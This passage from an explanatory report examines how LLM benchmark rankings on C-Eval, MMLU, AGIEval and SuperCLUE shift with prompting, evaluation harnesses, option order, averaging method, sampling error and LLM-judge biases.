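| Claude-instant-v1.0 | 40.6 (6) | 45.9 (4) | 5 | 44.5 (4) |
| ChatGLM-6B | 38.9 (7) | 34.5 (8) | 6 | 34.5 (5) |
| LLaMA-65B | 34.7 (8) | 38.8 (7) | 7 | 30.3 (7) |
| MOSS | 33.1 (9) | 31.1 (10) | 8 | 31.2 (6) |
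| Chinese-Alpaca-13B | 30.9 (10) | 26.7 (11) | – | – |
| Chinese-LLaMA-13B | 29.6 (11) | 33.3 (9) | 9 | 25.4 (9) |

Between the zero-shot and five-shot rankings, three models moved two places and four moved one. The squared differences add up to (3 × 4) + (4 × 1) = 16, so rho = 1 − (6 × 16)/(11 × 120) ≈ 0.93. The top three stayed in order, but the relative order of Bloomz-mt and Claude-instant reversed.

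The ranking changes more between zero-shot answers and five-shot chain of thought. The squared rank differences for the nine models add up to 24, so Spearman's rho = 1 − (6 × 24)/(9 × 80) = 0.80. GLM-130B's fall from fourth to eighth accounts for 16 of the 24.

That comparison changes both the examples and the written reasoning. Adding only the examples gives a rho of 0.95 for the same nine models. Adding reasoning to a prompt that already has examples gives 0.78, so the reasoning caused most of the reordering.

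Huang and colleagues suggest that examples hurt GLM-130B, Bloomz-mt and three others because their instruction training included few or no prompts with examples. They also suspect that some models were never trained to use written reasoning. Extraction failures may also have contributed to low scores with reasoning. Chinese-LLaMA-13B scored 15.4% on C-Eval Hard with reasoning, which is too far below the 25% expected from guessing to be bad luck over about 1,400 questions.

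Neither ranking is correct in general. The zero-shot ranking is closer to ordinary use, because people rarely give a chatbot five solved exam questions first. Five-shot prompts are fairer to base models, which need examples of the expected kind of answer.

### The same MMLU questions in three harnesses

In 2023, users noticed that LLaMA-65B's MMLU score on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard was far below the one its developers had published. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the evaluation software. The company ran eight models through three programs that used the same questions and the same five examples per subject.

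The original MMLU code compared the probabilities of the four letters. HELM, Stanford's evaluation software, had the model generate its answer and accepted only the right letter, so the model that preferred "There" to B would have got the question about the list wrong. The early 2023 version of lm-evaluation-harness compared the probabilities of whole options, such as "B. 76". Unless the harness corrects for length, longer options tend to get lower probabilities because it multiplies the probabilities of more tokens.

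| Model | Original code, % | HELM, % | lm-evaluation-harness, early 2023, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

The rankings from the original code and HELM agree closely, with a rho of 0.93, and differ only in the order of the last three models, which all scored near chance. Between the original code and lm-evaluation-harness, rho is 0.79. The change at the top matters most here, as Falcon-40B scored almost eight points below LLaMA-65B with the original code but almost four points above it with lm-evaluation-harness. The harness's developers later changed their MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face began recalculating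 its leaderboard.

The weakest models scored higher when the harness compared whole options. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, found something similar with the cloze format. This format measures how probable each option's text is as a continuation of the question, without showing the model a list of options. Ten 7-billion-parameter models they had trained averaged 25.9% on MMLU when answering by letter and 37.5% in the cloze format. These models had evidently learned some of the material but couldn't yet connect an answer to its letter.

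For strong models, the difference goes the other way. Llama 3 70B scored 78.7% with letters and 60.6% in the cloze format. Across 70 models, the two sets of scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.92, so they usually identify the same models as strong. However, the public models Madaan and colleagues tested ranged from 0.5 to 236 billion parameters, so the correlation would probably be lower among models of similar strength.

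A shared harness helps only if developers use it. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticized model makers for reporting MMLU scores obtained with non-standard prompts, citing Google's announcement of Gemini Ultra. The group ran its own tests with a standard prompt and published every prompt and prediction so others could check how it had read each answer.

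The default settings in evaluation harnesses still differ from the benchmarks' original set-ups. EvalScope runs C-Eval with five examples, uses the validation questions by default, and prompts the model to end with a line consisting of the Chinese word for "answer" and a letter.

### Changing the order of the options

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, made small changes to MMLU and reported that the rankings of 11 open-weight models shifted by up to eight places. Yi-6B, for example, fell from third to seventh or eighth when rare symbols replaced the answer letters A to D, or when the harness used the cloze format.

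Their most extreme test put the correct answer in the same position in every question. Llama2-7b, which came last on the ordinary test with 41.8%, came first with 66.4% when every correct answer was A, but scored only 23.4% when every correct answer was D. The model was clearly biased towards the first option, even when that option was wrong.

According to Huang and colleagues, each answer position holds between 23% and 27% of the correct answers in both MMLU and C-Eval, so a model that always chose A would score about 23%. On the ordinary tests, a preference for one letter can't produce a high score by itself, but it lowers a model's score when it replaces answers that would otherwise be correct.

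Shuffling the options is a more realistic test. Alzahrani and colleagues did this for three subjects, after rewriting options that depend on their position, such as "all of the above". They report an agreement of 0.564 between the rankings before and after. They define their measure as (tau + 1)/2, which would make Kendall's tau about 0.13, but ordinary tau calculated from their accuracy tables matches the values they report. The shuffle therefore reversed about 12 of the 55 pairs of models. The three subjects have only about 300 questions in total, so some of these reversals were probably due to chance.

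For these models, small changes to the prompt's wording affected the ranking much less than changes to the order and labelling of the options or to the scoring method. When Alzahrani and colleagues removed the subject's name from the prompt or wrote "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", agreement with the original ranking stayed above 0.9.

C-Eval's overall scores were fairly stable when Huang and colleagues shuffled the answer options. They tried five random orders with three chat models, and the variance of the overall score was between 0.2 and 0.7, a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. The models averaged 50.5%, 45.9% and 38.8%, so shuffling was very unlikely to change their ranking.

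A model's total score can stay stable even when many of its answers change, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotated the options of 1,140 MMLU questions through every starting position. Their flip rate is the share of questions on which a model changed its answer at least once.

| Model | Accuracy, % | Flip rate, % |
|---|---|---|
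| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8 | 20.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1 | 54.7 |

The two weaker models changed their answers more often, but a more accurate model isn't always more stable. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini but slightly less stable. When the models had to reason before answering, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy rose by 7.3 points and its flip rate fell by 7.2 points. Llama-3.1-8B gained 6.5 points of accuracy, but its flip rate hardly changed. Hanna and Feng therefore recommend reporting stability alongside accuracy. All four models they tested are small or older, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well be more stable.

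### Averaging over subjects or over questions

A macro average is the mean of the subject scores, so every subject counts equally. A micro average is the share of all questions answered correctly, so subjects with more questions count more. MMLU's original scores are micro averages, while C-Eval and AGIEval use macro averages.

GPT-4's published zero-shot score on AGIEval is 56.4%. The benchmark has 20 tasks, but the score is the mean of 21 results because it also counts the SAT reading questions given without their passages. Leaving that result out raises the mean to 56.7%.

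| Tasks | Number of tasks | Questions | GPT-4's mean over tasks, % | GPT-4's share of questions correct, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese lawyer qualification | 2 | 2,000 | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| All others | 18 | 6,062 | 59.4 | 57.5 |
| Whole benchmark | 20 | 8,062 | 56.7 | 51.2 |

GPT-4 did badly on the two law tasks, which make up 10% of the tasks but 24.8% of the questions. The macro average weights them by their share of tasks, which gives (0.10 × 32.3) + (0.90 × 59.4) ≈ 56.7%. The micro average weights them by their share of questions, which gives (0.248 × 32.3) + (0.752 × 57.5) ≈ 51.2%. The law tasks account for about four of the 5.4 points between the averages. Most of the rest comes from the 1,000 competition mathematics problems, on which GPT-4 scored 35.7%.

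C-Eval's subjects are closer in size, and GPT-4 did about equally well in most of the four subject groups. Weighting the groups by their number of questions changes GPT-4's zero-shot score only from 66.4% to about 66.5%.

A macro average counts every subject equally, so a question in a small subject can carry much more weight than one in a large subject. C-Eval's validation set has 12 questions in middle school geography and 55 in college economics, so one geography question affects the overall score as much as about 4.6 economics questions.

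Leaderboards don't always make clear which average they use. In a post on Hugging Face's forum, *MMLU reproducibility issue*, ykoreeda (2023) reported that the macro average of the MMLU subjects did not match the leaderboard's figure. The leaderboard team replied that it processed the harness's results further before publishing them.

An average can also cover only part of a benchmark. Inspect Evals, a collection of tests hosted by the UK government, includes only AGIEval's English tasks, so its AGIEval score leaves out the Chinese law tasks that lower GPT-4's average so much.

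### Sampling error

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all those that could have been asked, so another equally good set would give a slightly different score. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √[p(1 − p)/n]

The true accuracy is within 1.96 standard errors of the score about 95% of the time. Madaan and colleagues use the same formula for their confidence intervals.

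| Questions | SE at 50% accuracy, points | 95% margin | SE at 90% accuracy, points | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU test, 14,079 | 0.42 | ±0.8 | 0.25 | ±0.5 |
| C-Eval test, 12,342 | 0.45 | ±0.9 | 0.27 | ±0.5 |
| AGIEval, 8,062 | 0.56 | ±1.1 | 0.33 | ±0.7 |
| C-Eval validation, 1,346 | 1.36 | ±2.7 | 0.82 | ±1.6 |
| One subject, 200 | 3.54 | ±6.9 | 2.12 | ±4.2 |

The formula is exact only for a micro average of independent questions, but it is a good guide for the others. ChatGPT's half-point lead over Claude-v1.3 on C-Eval was well within the margin of error, so it isn't surprising that the two swapped places in another setting. GLM-130B's fall from 44.0% to 28.8% was far too large for sampling error to explain. On a single subject with 200 questions, a five-point gap between two models that each score around 50% could easily be chance.

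When two models answer the same questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is usually smaller than it would be if the scores were independent, because a hard question tends to lower both. If two models each score about 70% on C-Eval's 12,342-question test, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of the questions, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.10/12,342), or 0.28 points. Treating the scores as independent would give 0.58. Calculating the smaller figure requires each model's individual answers, which leaderboards often don't publish.

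The standard error also leaves out random variation from training. Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting weights, and their MMLU scores had a standard deviation of about half a point. Those models scored barely above chance on MMLU, so the standard deviation may be different for stronger models.

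## Which abilities the exam scores reflect

Even a precise accuracy figure doesn't show why a model got questions right or wrong. To solve C-Eval's problem about mixing an acid with an alkali, a model has to read the conditions, recall how pH relates to concentration, work out that the acid neutralizes part of the alkali, and solve an equation. It could fail at any of these steps, or guess the right answer. Comparing scores across subjects and prompts partly separates these steps. Researchers have also graded wrong answers by hand and rated the questions.

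### Recall and calculation

Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2020 that nine of GPT-3's ten lowest MMLU scores were in STEM subjects with a lot of calculation. Its scores ranged from 26% in college chemistry, about what guessing would give, to 69% in US foreign policy. The researchers suggested that GPT-3 had learned facts more readily than procedures. For example, it could spell out PEMDAS, the acronym for the order of operations in arithmetic, but it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. GPT-3 also did badly in professional law and moral scenarios.

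In C-Eval's 2023 results, ChatGPT led GLM-130B by 12.3 points in STEM but by almost nothing in the humanities. Huang and colleagues concluded that Chinese training data had helped GLM-130B with Chinese subjects but that the model was far behind in advanced reasoning. The results for individual subjects support the conclusion about training data better than the one about reasoning.

| C-Eval subject, zero-shot | ChatGPT, % | GLM-130B, % | ChatGPT's lead, points |
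|---|---|---|---|
| Operating systems | 70.4 | 42.5 | 27.9 |
| Computer networks | 60.8 | 36.3 | 24.5 |
| Advanced mathematics | 38.2 | 28.9 | 9.3 |
| College physics | 34.1 | 29.5 | 4.6 |
| Law | 42.1 | 37.6 | 4.5 |
| Middle school history | 65.2 | 65.2 | 0.0 |
| Tour guide exam | 53.4 | 63.2 | −9.8 |
| Mao Zedong Thought | 56.6 | 67.6 | −11.0 |
| Modern Chinese history | 46.2 | 59.9 | −13.7 |

GLM-130B's leads in the last three subjects are all larger than sampling error would normally produce. Weak calculation can't explain these leads, so local knowledge probably affected the order of the models. The advantage didn't extend to every Chinese subject. ChatGPT led in both law and the legal professional exam, although Huang and colleagues name law as an area where Chinese-oriented models may do better.

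The evidence on reasoning is less clear. ChatGPT's average lead was only 6.0 points in the eight calculation-heavy subjects of C-Eval Hard, compared with 16.5 points in the other 12 STEM subjects. Its lead was largest, at about 25 points, in the four computing subjects, which presumably test a lot of terminology and factual knowledge. Much of the STEM gap could therefore come from differences in technical knowledge. The small lead on C-Eval Hard doesn't show that the two models reasoned equally well, because ChatGPT averaged only 36.7% there, and a model that guessed every answer would have been only 11.7 points behind.

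If a subject needs reasoning, a model should do better when it writes out its reasoning. Adding written reasoning to a five-example prompt left GPT-4's C-Eval average almost unchanged. Its score rose from 50.6% to 60.2% in college physics and from 53.6% to 62.0% in probability and statistics, but fell from 69.1% to 61.1% in high school physics. It improved in nine of the 20 STEM subjects and got worse in ten. Huang and colleagues suggest that many C-Eval subjects need little reasoning and that extra steps can lower accuracy. This explanation is plausible for high school politics, where GPT-4 lost 8.5 points, but less so for high school physics.

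These subjects have fewer than 200 test questions each, so some of the changes were probably due to chance. The pattern in mathematics is more convincing because it recurs. GPT-4 improved in four of C-Eval's five mathematics subjects. On AGIEval, when Zhong and colleagues gave it no examples, writing out its reasoning raised its score from 40.6% to 73.2% on the GRE and GMAT algebra problems and from 35.7% to 47.7% on competition mathematics.

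If a model scores higher when it writes out its reasoning before answering, that suggests the questions take several steps to solve. It is harder to interpret a score that doesn't improve. The LSAT's analytical reasoning section consists of long logic puzzles, yet GPT-4 scored 35.2% when it answered directly and 34.4% when it reasoned first, probably because its reasoning in 2023 was too unreliable to help.

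### The grading of AGIEval errors

Zhong and colleagues also looked at ChatGPT's errors. They had it explain its answers and sampled 100 wrong ones from each task. PhD students, researchers and other experts gave each a 1 or a 0 for understanding the question, recalling the right knowledge or formula, reasoning correctly and calculating correctly. They did not grade knowledge or calculation on tasks that needed little of either, such as the LSAT. Some samples must have been smaller than 100, because ChatGPT got 77.7% of the 206 SAT English questions right, which leaves only about 46 mistakes.

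ChatGPT usually understood the questions it got wrong, but reasoning was its weakest ability overall. It generally found the right formulas in mathematics but had trouble recalling specialist knowledge in law, biology and physics. It also calculated better in mathematics than in chemistry and biology, where it often had to substitute elements or other symbols into an expression.

In one LSAT puzzle, if Myers was on a team, neither Ortega nor Paine could be. ChatGPT rejected a team of Ortega, Paine, Thomson and Zayre because it included Ortega and Paine, although Myers wasn't on it. ChatGPT could handle simpler deductions. Told that three shelves held eight books, with at least two on each and more on the bottom than on the top, it worked out that the bottom shelf must hold at least three.

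The grades make the line between knowledge and reasoning look more certain than it is. In another puzzle, ChatGPT concluded that Rebecca's session was in the morning because it was on the same day as Kevin's morning session. Zhong and colleagues treat this as a lack of common-sense knowledge about mornings and days, but it could equally be a faulty inference. They classify a biology error as bad reasoning because ChatGPT replaced labelled amino acids with labelled tRNA, the molecule that carries them, though this could just as well be poor knowledge of biology.

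The grades cover only wrong answers, so a low reasoning grade doesn't mean ChatGPT reasoned badly across the whole exam. They also depend on its written explanations, which may not reflect how it reached its answers.

### Reading and language

AGIEval gives models SAT English questions both with and without the reading passages, which is an unusually direct test of reading. GPT-4 scored 88.8% with the passages and 51.0% without them. After correction for guessing, those scores are about 85% and 35%, so GPT-4 could answer roughly a third of the questions without the passages, perhaps because the answer options gave clues or because it had seen the passages in training. With five solved examples in the prompt, its score without the passages rose from 51.0% to 63.6%.

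AGIEval's bilingual LogiQA questions test language in a similar way. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the benefit of written reasoning depends on the language, because GPT-4 and ChatGPT both lost their lead in Chinese when they reasoned first. The paper's full results suggest a simpler explanation.

| Prompt | Text-Davinci-003, English / Chinese, % | ChatGPT, English / Chinese, % | GPT-4, English / Chinese, % |
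|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, direct answer | 22.7 / 40.3 | 35.0 / 41.0 | 49.3 / 58.8 |
| No examples, with reasoning | 36.9 / 36.7 | 39.9 / 38.9 | 57.8 / 57.5 |
| Five examples, direct answer | 43.5 / 43.2 | 43.5 / 46.2 | 63.9 / 65.0 |
| Five examples, with reasoning | 37.5 / 40.0 | 38.9 / 38.6 | 62.7 / 61.9 |

The English scores are much lower than the Chinese ones only in the first row. Adding five examples nearly closed the gap without any written reasoning, and adding reasoning as well lowered all six scores. Text-Davinci-003 did no better than chance in English without examples but reached 43.5% with them, so it evidently had some of the ability the questions require. The low English scores probably came from the English prompt or the way answers were extracted, and written reasoning happened to avoid the problem. A gap between a model's Chinese and English exam scores is therefore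 weak evidence of a difference in ability unless it persists across several prompts.

### Rating what each question requires

Exam names and subject labels are a rough guide to what questions require. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes to complete. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more.

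GPT-4o did the rating, following written descriptions of each level. To check it, the researchers had five people rate a sample and agree on a common set of ratings. GPT-4o's agreement with the group averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good. This was slightly above the 0.83 among the five people before they conferred. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) later published a revised version of the study in *Nature* under the same title.

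Zhou and colleagues looked for two faults in benchmarks. A benchmark lacks sensitivity if its questions don't cover a wide range of difficulty in the ability it is supposed to measure, and it lacks specificity if they also require other abilities. AGIEval's civil service questions, which come from LogiQA, are meant to measure logical reasoning, but the researchers found that these questions also made considerable demands on every other scale except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. The GRE and GMAT questions had low demands throughout and may be too easy. MMLU-Pro covered a wide range of difficulty but mixed many abilities. A high average on such a test shows that a model has a combination of abilities but doesn't show which one limits it.

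The ratings can also be used to measure models. For each scale, the researchers plotted a model's success rate against the level of demand, using only questions on which no other demand was higher. They fitted an S-shaped curve and defined the model's ability, roughly, as the level at which it would succeed half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge and correctly answered 62% of the questions used for that curve. Adding many copies of the hardest questions would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. Accuracy depends on the mix of questions, which is one reason a model can score very differently on two exams in the same subject.

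The 2026 version has an example of how knowledge and reasoning get mixed up in benchmark scores. Zhou and colleagues compared four benchmarks meant to test reasoning, using a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The model scored 90.5% on GSM8K (school word problems), 61.8% on the easy part of OlymMATH (olympiad problems), 59.1% on GPQA (advanced science questions) and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easy olympiad problems, but the model did slightly worse on it because it also requires much more scientific knowledge.

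Zhou and colleagues also found that reasoning models were clearly better at quantitative and logical reasoning, while knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. GPT-3 had trouble with the order of operations, but even a small reasoning model now gets nine in ten school word problems right. This indicates that low MMLU scores in calculation-heavy subjects were a weakness of the models of 2020, not a lasting feature of language models.

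This also affects rankings. In the 2025 version, the 14-billion-parameter model got 69.8% of all questions right and Llama-3.1-405B got 68.3%, but the smaller model was relatively strong in reasoning and the larger one in knowledge. An exam that gives more weight to recall should therefore favour Llama, and one that gives more weight to mathematics should favour the smaller model, even if both exams are fair.

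The ratings help predict which questions a model will get right, which is one reason to trust them. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to make these predictions from the ratings. Given one question the model answered correctly and one it got wrong, the program gave the first a higher chance of success 84% of the time on average for familiar benchmarks, and 75% for benchmarks it had not seen in training. Guessing would give 50%. The predictions are useful but far from perfect. The most accurate model in the study was OpenAI's o1, which newer models have long since overtaken.

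### Whether models fail the questions that people find hard

A person who can solve the hardest problems on an exam can usually solve the easy ones too. This may not be true of models, so a model's score may be a less specific measure of ability. *GAOKAO-Eval* (Lei, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the 2024 Gaokao papers, using models released before the exam so that the questions could not have been in their training data. Fifty-four experienced examiners marked the written answers without being told that models had produced them.

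Lei and colleagues compared the results with the Rasch model, a standard model in educational testing. If θ is a candidate's ability and b is a question's difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is

P = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

A candidate whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, which rises to 73% if the question is one unit easier. The curve of these probabilities fit the language models' scores very poorly; the paper gives R² as −0.23 in one place and −0.22 in another. R² is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a prediction that every question will get the average score, so the curve did worse than ignoring difficulty. Models often scored about as well on hard questions as on easy ones, and their scores varied widely among questions of similar difficulty.

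This is a good reason not to assume that a model with 90% on an exam can do everything that a person with 60% can. But the study doesn't isolate the cause. The difficulty ratings came from expert judgements and comparisons by language models, not from candidates' results. Some models received only the text of questions with images, so they could fail an easy question because the diagram was missing. The Rasch curve represents how people should perform in theory, so the study doesn't show how well it would have fitted real candidates on the same papers.

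When Lei and colleagues measured difficulty by how much reasoning o1 wrote for each question, R² rose to 0.10. This is still low, but it suggests that different things make a question hard for models and for people. The finding is compatible with the general-scales study, in which success fell steadily as demands rose, because a single rating of human difficulty may predict a model's errors poorly even if separate ratings for knowledge and reasoning predict them fairly well.

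### Multiple choice as a proxy

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Some 38.2% of the benchmarks took questions from human exams or other existing sources. Reviewers who assessed the same paper agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate.

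The review recommends that reasoning tests which also require knowledge measure that knowledge separately and adjust for it. The closest check in AGIEval is the SAT questions without passages. Researchers can also compare scores across benchmarks, since tests of the same ability should agree more closely than tests of different abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes how factor analysis can formalise this comparison.

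MMLU, C-Eval and AGIEval leave out much of what people now use models for. Each question stands alone, so they don't test whether a model can keep track of a long conversation or correct itself after a user objects. They include no essays, so they don't test writing, and they don't test whether a model can search for information or use other software. They also don't test whether a model behaves safely, since one that does well on MMLU's moral scenarios could still help someone commit fraud.

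Huang and colleagues acknowledge most of these gaps, and list tool use, safety, bias and robustness as future work. They defend multiple-choice questions as a "simple but good proxy" for a model's potential. They think further instruction training could easily turn the abilities behind a high score into useful applications.

This position was reasonable in 2023, when many developers were choosing a base model to build on and wanted to know what each candidate had learned. A model that can't pick the right treatment from four options is unlikely to suggest it without them. But Huang and colleagues did not test whether models with higher C-Eval scores became more useful after further training. Bean and colleagues also object that multiple-choice tests can be gamed and rarely resemble real use.

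Developers can train models to do well on exams. Lei and colleagues trained a model called WQX on Gaokao material and reported gains on MMLU, CMMLU, C-Eval and MATH, which they interpreted as a broad improvement in ability. But all four are exam-style tests, so the gains could also come from practice at answering exam questions.

Exam scores are the strongest evidence of academic knowledge, which the questions test fairly directly. They are weaker evidence of writing and conversation skills, where the link has to be checked against ratings of models' answers. They are weak evidence of safe conduct, because the knowledge that raises a chemistry score can also help a model answer a dangerous request.

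## How SuperCLUE grades open-ended Chinese answers

SuperCLUE's makers designed it in 2023 to test the conversation and writing skills that exam questions leave out. The tasks and scoring have since changed. By July 2026, coding, mathematics, science and following exact instructions made up three quarters of the score, so SuperCLUE scores from 2023 and 2026 measure quite different things.

### The three parts of the 2023 edition

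Xu and colleagues built the 2023 edition from three parts, CArena, OPEN and CLOSE. CArena is a set of about 9,900 votes that users cast from May 2023 on a website called the LangYa Leaderboard. A user typed a request, received answers from two anonymous models and said which was better. The site paired models using Elo ratings, a system from chess that estimates players' strength from their results.

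The researchers treated each model's win-and-tie rate in these votes as the standard for how well it served real users. For a model with W wins, T ties and L losses,

win-and-tie rate = (W + T) / (W + T + L)

A vote with a winner counts as a success for one of the two models, while a tie counts for both. If a share t of the votes are ties and every model takes part equally often, the average success rate is therefore (1 + t)/2. The seven models with published CArena results scored between 69.0% and 86.7%, with an average of 80.4%. If they mostly met one another, about 61% of the votes must have been ties. The top three were within 1.1 points of each other, so the votes are more useful for identifying weak models than for choosing the best one.

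From the users' requests, Xu and colleagues derived ten categories of ability:

- understanding a text and extracting information from it
- small talk
- conversation that depends on earlier turns
- creative and other writing
- general knowledge
- programming
- logic and reasoning
- calculation
- role-play
- safety

The SuperCLUE team labelled 300 requests by hand and used them to train BERT, a small, older language model, to label the rest. Four people then corrected BERT's labels.

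OPEN has 600 questions. Half are first questions, 30 in each category, written to resemble real requests, and the other half are follow-ups to them. CLOSE turns the 300 first questions into multiple choice. GPT-3.5 wrote four options for each question and marked the right one. People then checked every item in three stages, with three reviewers at each stage.

Converting open-ended questions to multiple choice changes some more than others. One CLOSE item asks which writer a well-known saying about a drunkard and his wine comes from, and the correct option is Ouyang Xiu. Recognising his name is a fairly similar task to recalling it. Another question asks for ways to dissuade a friend, Xiaohong, from copying exaggerated weight-loss methods from the internet. In the multiple-choice version, the model only has to recognise the sensible course of action, not write something persuasive.

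### How GPT-4's verdicts became a score

GPT-4 compared each model's answers to the OPEN questions with ChatGPT's, and the model's score was the share of comparisons it won or tied. For follow-up questions, GPT-4 also received the first exchange but was instructed to focus on the second.

Because ties count as successes, a model that is only as good as ChatGPT can score well above 50%. For example, a model that wins 30% of the comparisons, ties 40% and loses 30% scores 70%. The models were never compared with each other on these questions, so their order depends on how each did against ChatGPT.

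| Model | First questions, % | Follow-ups, % | All, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94.5 | 94.9 | 94.6 |
| Claude-instant-v1 | 69.6 | 69.4 | 69.5 |
| MiniMax | 65.3 | 47.3 | 57.9 |
| Wenxin Yiyan (Baidu) | 57.1 | 41.7 | 50.5 |
| SparkDesk (iFLYTEK) | 59.5 | 32.6 | 48.9 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 42.3 | 30.7 | 36.5 |

All eight Chinese models did worse on the follow-ups than on the first questions, while GPT-4 and Claude-instant did equally well on both. Single-turn tests would not have shown this weakness, and would have ranked SparkDesk above Wenxin Yiyan, which did better on the follow-ups.

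Some scores are based on fewer verdicts than others. In small talk, GPT-4 scored 100% on the first questions, 85.71% on the follow-ups and 97.30% on both together. These figures are only possible with 30 first questions and seven follow-ups, one of which GPT-4 lost. The same arithmetic over all ten categories suggests that about 156 of GPT-4's 300 follow-ups counted, compared with all 300 for ChatGLM2-6B. Perhaps the judge gave no usable verdict on the others. If those were harder or easier than average, the comparison between the two models is slightly unfair.

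Results for a single category are even less reliable. With 30 questions and a score near 50%, the margin of sampling error is about 18 points either way, compared with four points for all 600 questions.

A high win-and-tie rate also doesn't mean that the answers were right. GPT-4 won or tied every comparison in calculation and in logic and reasoning, but on the multiple-choice versions of the same questions, it chose the right option only 53.3% of the time in calculation and 40.0% in logic and reasoning. This may be partly because an answer can be wrong and still beat or tie with ChatGPT's. The multiple-choice prompt may also have lowered GPT-4's scores, because it told models to reply with only a letter, so GPT-4 couldn't work through the problem first. GPT-4 also judged its own answers, and may have missed its own mistakes.

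### What the 80% agreement with people means

Xu and colleagues had people judge a sample of the answers in the same way as GPT-4, and reported 80% agreement. This figure is a Pearson correlation of 0.80 between the average win rates given by people and by GPT-4, not the share of answers on which they reached the same verdict.

An invented example with three models shows the difference. The rates are the shares of answers judged at least as good as ChatGPT's.

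| Model | Rate from people, % | Rate from GPT-4, % | Possible agreement on single answers, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | 50 | 20–80 |
| Q | 50 | 60 | 10–90 |
| R | 70 | 70 | 40–100 |

The correlation between the two columns of rates is exactly 1, because GPT-4's rate is always 35 points plus half of the people's rate. But GPT-4 and people may disagree about many of the answers. For model P, at best, GPT-4 accepts every answer that people accept plus another 20% of the answers, and they agree on 80%. At worst, GPT-4 accepts none of the answers that people accept, and they agree only on the 20% that both reject. If people accept a share h of the answers and the judge accepts a share g, their agreement on single answers lies between |h + g − 1| and 1 − |h − g|. Their average agreement over these three models could be anywhere from 23% to 90%.

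The correlation matters more for ranking models, since errors on single answers can cancel out. A correlation of 0.80 is good enough to tell GPT-4 from the weakest models, but it is weak support for ranking Wenxin Yiyan 1.6 points above SparkDesk. If it was calculated from one pair of rates for each of the 11 models, it is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 0.95. A developer who wants to know which of a model's answers were bad needs the rate of agreement on single answers, preferably with the rate at which two people agree for comparison.

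### Biases of model judges

Xu and colleagues say they reduced three known problems with LLM judges: favoring answers because of their position, favoring long answers, and having difficulty grading mathematics and reasoning. They don't report how large these problems were before or after.

Testers often deal with position bias by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders, but the score then depends on how they treat conflicting verdicts. Suppose a judge can't tell two answers apart and always picks the first. A model's win-and-tie rate is 100% if its answers always come first, 0% if they always come second, and about 50% if the order is random. If the tester uses both orders and records conflicting verdicts as ties, the rate is 100%, because ties count as successes. This method is fair to both answers, but it inflates the score and hides differences between models.

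One of the paper's own examples suggests that a preference for fuller answers remained. The example is a riddle about how to throw a ball so that it comes back without touching anything and without anyone returning it. The usual solution is to throw it straight up. GPT-4 chose an answer with tips on spin, the choice of ball and practice, describing it as more comprehensive and useful. It noted that the other answer mentioned gravity, but marked it down for not explaining how to make the ball spin. GPT-4's explanation didn't mention throwing the ball upwards. This is only one case, but Xu and colleagues chose it to illustrate how the judging works.

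Checking a judge against people doesn't necessarily reveal this bias, because people have it too. *大模型榜单，能不能信？* ("Can model leaderboards be trusted?"; 雷晶 (Lei Jing), 2026) describes how Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on LM Arena in 2025, tuned for conversation, that wrote long answers full of emoji. It came second in the users' votes but dropped to fifth when the site adjusted for style. An LLM judge that favored the same style would have agreed well with those users, and both would have rewarded style as well as content.

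Judges can be too lenient even when a question has a definite answer, as the judge was in the study of translated MMLU questions. This leniency doesn't change the ranking if it raises every model's score equally, but it helps models whose wrong answers sound convincing.

GPT-4 was both the judge and the winner in the 2023 results, so it is hard to rule out self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models. GPT-4 probably deserved first place, since it also led on CLOSE, where no model judged the answers, but the size of its lead is less certain.

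### How the meaning of a SuperCLUE score has changed

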